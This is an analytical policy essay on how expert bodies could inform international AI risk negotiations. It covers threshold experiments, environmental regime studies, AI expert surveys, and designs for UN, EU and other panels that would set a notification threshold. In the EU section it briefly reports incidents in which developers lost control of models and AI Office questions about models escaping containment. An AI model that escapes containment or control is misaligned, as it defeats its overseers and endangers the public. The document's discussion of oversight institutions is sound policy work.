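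The formula also suggests that experts can help by making cooperation cheaper, even without locating the danger point. If the expensive chips had cost €0.20 instead of €1, cooperation could have held across a range of 100 chips, the widest in the experiment. The ozone treaty's engineers did something like this when they found cheaper substitutes for CFCs. Barrett and Dannenberg themselves recommend penalties such as the ozone treaty's trade restrictions, which give countries a reason to cooperate that does not depend on the science.

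A game played by students for small sums leaves out much of what happens between governments, which negotiate repeatedly, differ in wealth and can punish one another. Some of these differences probably help governments cooperate. In a related experiment in Magdeburg, groups coped better with an uncertain threshold when members signalled early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly. Groups did particularly badly when they didn't know the odds of each possible threshold, which is closer to the position of AI negotiators.

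### Comparing assessments and treaties

Laboratory games provide little evidence about how a real report enters a real negotiation. The Global Environmental Assessments project studied that question for several years. Its main book opens with *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* (Clark, Mitchell and Cash, 2006), which introduces nine case studies. Two examine assessments in international talks, on climate change and on trade in genetically modified organisms. Four look at countries or regions, including India's response to climate and biodiversity reports and the use of acid rain research in Central and Eastern Europe. The last three concern local decisions by coastal planners in Maine and Hawaii, farmers in Zimbabwe and users of a large aquifer in the United States.

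The researchers first defined influence as making governments or others act differently than they otherwise would have. They found this too narrow, because effects can be indirect and slow, so they also counted changes in who took part in an issue, what those people wanted and believed, how they described the problem, and which institutions dealt with it. They did not give the cases numerical scores. The broader definition let them notice, for example, that projections of sea-level rise had little direct effect on coastal policy in Maine and Hawaii but contributed to longer-term changes. It also makes influence easier to find, since almost any well-known report changes how somebody talks about a problem.

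Clark and colleagues concluded that the process of producing an assessment mattered more than the published report. They also found, as did the 2003 article that Cash co-wrote, that credibility alone was not enough. Global assessments of climate and biodiversity had much less influence in India than in developed countries. In Central and Eastern Europe, acid rain assessments gained influence mainly because the politics around them changed, while the assessments changed less. The project set out to explore propositions for others to test, so these conclusions are best read as well-informed suggestions.

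In *Environmental regime effectiveness* (Miles et al., 2002), a group led by Edward Miles and Arild Underdal tried to measure the success of regimes, the sets of rules and bodies that states create to manage a shared problem. The group compared 14 regimes, including the ozone treaty, the Mediterranean Action Plan, whaling and, despite the book's title, nuclear non-proliferation. It split them into parts and periods to get 44 cases, 37 of which it could use to study effectiveness.

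The researchers wrote a case study of each regime and then rated it on fixed scales. One scale ran from 1, where the parties' interests were mostly compatible, to 4, where they strongly conflicted. The researchers also judged how well people understood the problem and how capable the regime was of solving it. They measured success by how far behaviour had changed compared with what would probably have happened without the regime, and by how close the result came to the best the states could have achieved together.

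Capable regimes that dealt with a fairly well-understood problem and compatible interests had a 95% chance of significantly improving behaviour, compared with about 11% for weak regimes that dealt with a poorly understood problem and conflicting interests. Because the two groups also differed in capability and interests, these figures don't show how much knowledge contributed by itself.

Breitmeier, Underdal and Young (2011), in *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, tried to separate the three, using the same data and a second database of 23 regimes. They looked for combinations of conditions that accompanied success. A good understanding of the problem was part of all but one of these combinations in the first database and all of them in the second, but it was not enough on its own. It also seemed to reduce the effect of conflicting interests, while uncertainty and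 conflict together were especially damaging. This is consistent with the threshold game, in which uncertainty does most harm when each player already has a reason to hold back.

Some of the numbers are less firm. The correlation between improving knowledge and changing behaviour was 0.59 in the first database, after controlling for other factors one at a time. The nearest equivalent in the larger database, between improving knowledge and compliance, was 0.28. The analysts also knew the outcomes when they judged how well people had understood each problem, and a problem that states have solved can easily look better understood than it was.

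#### Which cases get studied

Both projects share a more basic weakness. Their databases include only regimes that exist, so they omit problems on which states never managed to create one. Governments also often call in experts when they already lean towards agreement, so expert knowledge could be correlated with success even if the experts changed nobody's mind.

The assessments project is somewhat less exposed to selection bias because it deliberately included reports that had little effect. But in nearly all its cases, somebody had wanted an assessment enough to organise one. To measure what experts add, researchers would need to compare similar disputes with and without them, and governments are unlikely to arrange that. The experiments avoid this problem because researchers randomly assigned the charts participants saw or set the threshold themselves, but no participant was negotiating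 a real treaty.

### How far AI experts agree

Research on how negotiators use expert findings is of limited help if the experts have not agreed on a finding. AI researchers agree on more than their public arguments suggest, but they disagree about much of what a treaty would need.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports one of the largest surveys, which questioned 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the date for fully automating every occupation was 2116. The two milestones are so similar that the 69-year gap must come largely from the wording. The first date was also 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before.

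Expert opinion still varied widely in 2025. In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 respondents thought scaling up current methods alone was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AI with general human abilities. That autumn, the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from a panel of 339 experts. On average, they gave a 23% chance to rapid progress by 2030, in which AI would outperform any human software engineer and develop cancer cures by itself. They gave a 28% chance to slow progress, in which AI would remain a useful assistant. Even so, the median expert expected AI to matter about as much as electricity or the car by 2040.

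These surveys came before the jump in test scores that the UN Panel reported in July 2026, so experts may well expect faster progress now. They have underestimated AI progress before. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the same institute, specialists gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and forecasters with strong records gave it 2.3%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

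Experts disagree most about the risk of catastrophe. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, but the mean was about 16% because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on how the question was worded, 38% to 51% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

Discussion does not seem to narrow this gap much. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The worried group, all specialists, estimated a 20% chance that an AI catastrophe would threaten humanity's existence by 2100. The sceptics, mostly skilled general forecasters, estimated 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find the questions on which they differed, but neither changed its estimate much. The Paris negotiators moved further, by a fifth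 of the way towards the forecast.

Experts agree much more widely that the risks deserve attention. About 70% of the researchers in the Grace survey wanted more priority for AI safety research, and 86% thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. In Severin Field's smaller 2025 survey of 111 experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of about 1,000 AI experts in the United States, 56% worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would go too far. People who care about a subject are more likely to answer surveys on it, and only about 15% of those Grace's team contacted responded, so the true majorities may be smaller.

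A negotiator could use these results to justify talks, research funding or a duty to report incidents. The results don't provide a number for a red line, because experts disagree on how capable a system has to be before it becomes dangerous. In the threshold game, this kind of uncertainty causes cooperation to fail.

Expert answers to narrower questions are more useful to negotiators. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biosecurity and biology experts about the risk of human-caused epidemics, accidental or deliberate, that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the current risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems, and falling back to about 0.4% if governments also required safeguards on AI models and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that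 level only after 2030, but tests the institute ran with a biosecurity group suggested that a model released in April 2025 had already done so.

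## Designs for an AI risk assessment body, compared

The biosecurity experts gave useful answers because the Forecasting Research Institute asked them narrow questions. An assessment body for AI will also need narrow questions, and rules about who may ask them. Suppose several governments are drafting an agreement to warn one another about dangerous AI models, and their negotiators ask, "Above what capability should states have to notify each other?"

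Governments have to decide how much risk a state may run before it must tell its neighbours, but experts can inform that decision. They can estimate what a model at a given capability level could help someone do, how reliably tests would show that it had reached that level, and how many models would reach it in a year. A body that makes no recommendations would provide only these estimates.

A risk assessment can use a list of questions instead of a number. The World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks give governments four questions, such as whether an event is unusual and whether it could spread to other countries. A government that answers yes to any two must notify the organisation within 24 hours. AI negotiators might prefer a similar list, since nobody can yet convert a model's test score into an amount of harm.

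### Plans for a UN body

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the September 2024 final report of Secretary-General Guterres's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, recommended a scientific panel of experts serving as individuals. Each year the panel would survey AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, and it could publish extra reports when new risks emerged. The report described the panel's output in more detail than its dealings with governments. The experts would probably have decided for themselves whether to write about notification, and no state could have vetoed their answer.

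A month earlier, Pouget and colleagues had concluded that no single body could do everything governments wanted, so they proposed two. Scientists and governments would write a broad UN report together over several years, as they do at the IPCC. Independent academics would write a narrower annual report on the risks of the most advanced systems. This report would succeed the Safety Report and have a permanent home. Governments might endorse the academics' list of questions but would have no control over the text.

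Both bodies could take up the notification question. The academics could answer within a year and include forecasts, which governments tend to dispute. The UN body would take five to seven years, if the IPCC is a guide, and any state could delay agreement on the wording. But a government that had accepted that wording could not easily dismiss it afterwards.

Pouget and colleagues also considered the UN's committee on atomic radiation, UNSCEAR. Governments commission its reports, supply data and review drafts, but do not approve the text. They thought this would work less well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and only 31 countries have scientists on the committee. The General Assembly nevertheless chose something similar for the UN Panel. AI therefore has two independent assessments but no government-approved one, which was meant to be the UN's special contribution.

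In their *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), Morse, Trager and Lall tried to combine independent expertise and approval by states in one body. Trager also co-wrote the Carnegie paper. A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government would draft a yearly report, using material from four working groups of similar size. A council of 40 states, elected by the General Assembly for three-year terms, would approve the report.

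This plan suits the notification question best because one working group would suggest thresholds for capabilities and risk. The council could ask that group for a special report, but the group's chair would decide whether to write it. An answer might take less than six months. Under the plan, experts would also include every credible position, so the council might receive three possible thresholds with an argument for each. Negotiators could use these, provided the experts said how many of them supported each one.

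Researchers at Umeå University (Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, 2025) proposed a body with a looser mandate in *Submission to the United Nations*. Its 35 to 50 experts could give unsolicited advice, publish rapid briefings as needed, and resolve disputes over matters such as algorithmic discrimination. The power to resolve disputes would have made the panel a kind of court and given governments and companies another reason to fight over its membership.

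### Fourteen states or one

The Oxford plan departs most from UN practice in its voting rule. Changing the experts' text would take two-thirds of the 40-member council, or 27 votes, so any 14 states could protect it. Under diplomatic consensus, one state can delay a sentence. In Berlin in 2014, ten of the 107 governments signed the reservation against grouping countries by income. Under a two-thirds rule, deleting the figures would have required 72 votes.

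The rule protects individual sentences better than it protects the whole report. The council also has to approve the report, again by 27 votes if consensus fails. Fourteen states could therefore block the whole report over a threshold they lacked the votes to change. Morse and colleagues describe the experts' text as the default for adoption but do not explain what happens if the council rejects it. The simplest solution would be to publish it anyway, marked as unapproved.

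The result would also depend on who sat on the council. The main bloc of developing countries has 134 of the UN's 193 members. In a council with the same proportions, it would hold about 28 of the 40 seats, just enough to rewrite the experts' text if all 28 voted together. Such unity seems unlikely on AI. In November's committee vote on Russia's draft resolution, only 58% of the votes cast were in favor. Morse and colleagues would also reserve three or four seats for each region, and they want a custom of always electing the leading AI countries.

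Abstentions could reduce the number of votes needed to change the text. The General Assembly excludes them when it calculates a two-thirds majority. If the council did the same and ten members abstained, 20 votes would be enough. The plan seems to require two-thirds of all members, but a treaty or resolution would have to state that explicitly.

A single council member that lost the vote could record its dissent in a footnote, but the 153 states outside the council could not, even though the plan needed their votes in the General Assembly.

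### The EU panel's alert

The EU's scientific panel already exists, and it can require an official response. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules. The Commission appoints up to 60 experts for two years, and they serve as individuals. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists 60 members, 11 of them from outside the EU and the rest of the European Economic Area. The 11 include two Americans, a Chinese researcher and Yoshua Bengio, who has a role in all three main official expert bodies on AI.

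The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert". Members can send one if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk in the EU, or that it meets the AI Act's conditions for "systemic risk", a category with stricter duties. An alert needs 31 votes, a majority of all members. It goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, which include demanding documents, testing the model and ordering the developer to act.

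European law also requires developers to tell the Commission within two weeks if they have used more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model. The Commission can change that threshold, and the panel's regular tasks include advising on how to classify models. A government could not put the notification question to the panel directly, but the AI Office could, and panel members can prepare an alert on their own initiative. Before the office acts on an alert, it has to inform the AI Board, where every member state has a seat. An alert that leads to action would therefore reach all 27 EU governments, but not the US or Chinese governments.

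The panel depends heavily on the office it advises. The AI Office and the Commission's research service provide its secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The office must give reasons for refusing a request for company information, but the regulation does not require it to give reasons for closing an alert. The two-week limit is also less strict than it seems, because it starts only when the office considers the alert complete.

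The Commission appointed the members in June 2026, 15 months after it adopted the rules, and they do not appear to have issued an alert yet. On 9 October they held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, members have since contributed to the questions that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed, whereas IPCC authors have no comparable way to question oil companies.

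The EU's alert system works because member governments have already given the Commission legal power over companies that sell in Europe. A UN body with the same rules would have no authority with comparable power to receive its alerts.

### Government testers and the proposals of 2026

Several governments have AI safety institutes, which test models themselves. In 2024, ten countries and the EU announced that they would link theirs in a network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

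Pouget and colleagues compared three possible hosts for the independent yearly report: the network, the OECD and the International Science Council, which brings together scientific organisations from many countries. They rated the network strong on robustness, because a small group of friendly countries seemed unlikely to quarrel, but weak on global inclusion. The robustness rating now looks generous, since the United States declined to back the 2026 Safety Report. They thought the OECD the most competent of the three, though many countries see it as a rich countries' club. The Science Council did best on independence and inclusion, but its funding often comes project by project.

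The institutes could not set a notification threshold, because each answers to its own government and most countries have no institute. But they could develop a common way to measure models against one. If British and Japanese testers get different scores for the same model, it could cross a treaty threshold in one country but not the other. The institutes' joint exercises in 2024 and 2025 dealt with such problems. A government that disliked the results could presumably keep its institute out of the next exercise or withhold its data.

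Two political texts from the autumn of 2026 go further. On 21 September, leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, a joint appeal organised by Finland and Norway (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This is close to a notification duty, but the leaders did not specify who would set the thresholds or determine that a model had crossed one. The United States and China did not join the appeal (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia*, 2026), and neither did Britain or France.

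Britain and France did sign the second text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), on 9 November, with seven other governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI but not Google or Meta. The signatories agreed to work on common evaluation standards and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also recognised the value of sharing information about serious incidents and "material precursor signals of serious harm", which would surely include a model crossing a dangerous threshold. But they promised only to explore whether they needed a mechanism for sharing it. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, the French safety centre that helped to launch the Global Call for AI Red Lines, thought the declaration too weak.

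Canada is promoting a Technology Stability Board. On 3 December its AI minister, Evan Solomon, told reporters that governments needed to set one up very quickly, according to Karadeglija (2026), in *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which governments created after the 2008 financial crisis and which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, chaired from 2011 to 2018. The Financial Stability Board's members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators, including those of the United States and China. It works by consensus, and its decisions have no legal force. Even so, it publishes a yearly list of banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system, based on a scoring method that supervisors agreed on, and the listed banks have to hold more capital. If Canada has this model in mind, the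 officials who apply an AI threshold would also design it. That would make the board practical, but less independent than the bodies the scientists propose.

Canada has not published detailed rules, and the Finnish-Norwegian institution is still only an idea. The other designs would deal with the notification question as follows:

| Design | Who may raise it | Who drafts the answer | Who approves it | Time | One objecting state |
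| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN advisory body, 2024 | Mainly the experts | The experts | The experts | Up to a year | Has no veto |
| Carnegie's UN report | Governments, when they agree the scope | Scientists, with government comments | All governments | Five to seven years | Can block wording |
| Carnegie's independent report | The academics, on a scope governments may endorse | The academics | The academics | A year | Has no veto |
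| Oxford plan | The council or the experts, if the group's chair agrees | The experts | 27 of 40 states | Six months to a year | Can add a footnote if it is on the council |
| EU panel | The AI Office or panel members | Usually three members | 31 of 60 members for an alert | Two weeks for the office to respond to an alert | Has no vote on the panel |
| Institutes' network | The institutes | Their technical staff | Each government, for its own results | Probably months | Can withhold its results |

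### How far AI moves during one cycle

The time column matters more for AI than for most subjects. The UN Panel's July report found that the complexity of the tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to seven months, according to Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). Researchers usually measure complexity by how long a task would take a skilled person. On that trend, it would double about two to three times a year.

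| Process | Time | Doublings | Growth in task length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Office's response to an alert | 2 weeks | About 0.1 | 5–8% |
| Yearly report | 1 year | About 2–3 | 3–8 times |
| A special report like the IPCC's on 1.5 °C | Just under 3 years | 5–8.5 | 30–360 times |
| Full IPCC-style cycle | 6–7 years | 10–21 | 1,200 to 2 million times |

Suppose the best models can do tasks that take a person eight hours, and negotiators are considering a threshold of 40 hours. Reaching it would take 2.3 doublings, or between 9 and 16 months. Experts who took a year to advise might report shortly before the first model reached the threshold, or a few months after. Experts on a six-year cycle would report long after.

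The figures for the longest cycle should not be taken literally. Ten to 21 doublings would turn a one-hour task into one that takes between eight months and a thousand years of full-time work, and task length would stop being a useful measure well before that. Progress may also slow, but even at half the speed, a six-year cycle would contain at least five doublings.

Thresholds go out of date quickly, but a slow body could still advise on questions whose answers last longer, such as what a notification should contain, who should receive it and how to protect trade secrets in it. A description such as "can carry out a cyberattack on a power company without human help" would also stay current longer than a benchmark score or an amount of computing power. Negotiators could put the description in the treaty and let a faster body update the tests for it every year, much as the ozone treaty's parties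 can tighten a limit without a new amendment.

### Getting at the companies' evidence

Any AI risk assessment body will need evidence that AI companies hold. Experts would want to know which models a company already uses internally, how those models did on dangerous tasks, and which tests failed. The UN Panel and the Safety Report have no legal power to demand this evidence.

The European Commission has been able to demand access to the most capable models since 2 August 2026, though its evaluation unit had only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If a third of the panel's 60 members agree, the member leading a task can ask the AI Office to demand information from a developer. The office has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and it must consider trade secrets.

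Under the confidentiality rules, only the member leading the task and two contributors may see what the company sends, and only for a limited time. An alert needs 31 votes, so at least 28 of the members who voted for it would have to trust three colleagues about confidential documents they had not read themselves. The panel could ease this problem by publishing its reasoning without the company's data, much as JECFA published its ractopamine calculation.

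Pouget and colleagues suggested that companies could give data to a trusted intermediary, which would filter, combine and anonymise it before passing it on. Governments could encourage honest reporting by requiring it by law or by protecting companies that shared information in good faith. Pouget and colleagues thought safety institutes were well placed to act as the intermediary, but expected those with regulatory powers, such as the EU's AI Office, to have a different relationship with companies. Companies will probably be less open with a body that can fine them than with one that only tests their models.

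Since October 2026, outside evaluators working inside AI companies have provided another route. Anthropic announced that month that it had given six people from METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions but cannot stop METR from publishing. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that let OpenAI remove confidential material and ask for publication delays. These evaluators may learn about a dangerous capability before the public or most governments do. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks, but bank examiners have legal authority, and a bank can't choose its examiner or end the arrangement.

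The Paris signatories took the same voluntary approach. Developers promised to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing arrangements, so a company could sign without changing much. The AI Office has at least begun to define who counts as an independent evaluator and has published a workshop report on the subject, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

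Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in this field because many of the people who know how to test the most advanced models have worked with the companies that make them. The EU bars from its panel anyone who works for an AI developer or has a contract with one that could affect their independence. It also publishes members' declarations of interest, including relevant circumstances of close family. Marius Hobbhahn, a member of the panel, co-founded Apollo Research, one of the organisations with an OpenAI agreement, and it is not obvious how the rule applies in such a case. This does not imply anything improper, and the public declarations let others judge.

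The Oxford plan would allow up to three people with industry ties in each working group of 15 to 20 and keep them off the main committee. Industry would have an advisory council that could add a footnote to the report if its members were unanimous. The EU can be stricter because it can demand documents. A body without that power probably needs some insiders, as the ozone treaty's technology panel did, to know what to look for.

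An evaluator could notify governments that a developer had a model above the threshold without describing how the model worked. Even that could be sensitive, since Beijing would learn when an American company had made a breakthrough, and Washington when a Chinese one had. Each government would have to judge whether knowing about the other's models was worth revealing its own.

### One body or several

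The first argument for a single body is that it would reduce the workload. A foreign ministry with two people on AI can't follow the UN Panel, the Safety Report, the EU panel and the institutes' network, and new bodies keep appearing. According to Reuters, the UN's telecommunications agency joined in announcing another AI commission, co-chaired by Rwanda's president and Salesforce's chief executive, on the day the UN Panel published its first report. The bodies also compete for the same few experts, and companies would have to answer similar questions several times.

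Conflicting findings are a more serious problem. The EU's assessment of beef hormones contradicted JECFA's, and the dispute lasted years. If two bodies proposed different notification thresholds, each government could cite whichever one its companies had not reached.

Supporters of having several bodies argue that one institution can't be fast, independent and acceptable to every government at once. A second body could also publish reports if the first stalled. The IPCC has no such backup while its members argue about their timetable. Governments can have more confidence in a finding that two groups of scientists reach separately, though the agreement is weaker evidence if the same people, such as Yoshua Bengio, sit on both.

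Pouget and colleagues wanted formal but loose links between their two bodies. The UN could sign an agreement asking for the independent report each year as evidence for its own, and each body could send observers to the other. They warned against linking the two publication dates, because a delay at the UN would then hold up the scientists, and against pressure to make the findings match. If governments would fund only one process, they thought a scientific report under the UN was the most realistic choice.

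Their division makes sense for gathering and assessing evidence, but it's a poor way to set the threshold. Two thresholds would probably be worse than one imperfect threshold, so a single group of governments should choose it and revise it on a fixed schedule. The safety institutes could agree on the tests, and the UN Panel or the Safety Report could describe what models at each level can do. The institution that Finland and Norway want, or Canada's board, would then choose the threshold.

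The main obstacle is the United States. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has acknowledged that Washington opposes international regulation (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). She has since said that Brussels is pursuing the subject through the G7, the G20 and the UN (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The 20 countries behind the September call could start notifying one another without the Americans, but they would have little to report. The EU might be able to help, since American developers that sell in Europe already have to notify the Commission when they pass its computing threshold. However, trade secret protections would limit what the Commission could pass on.
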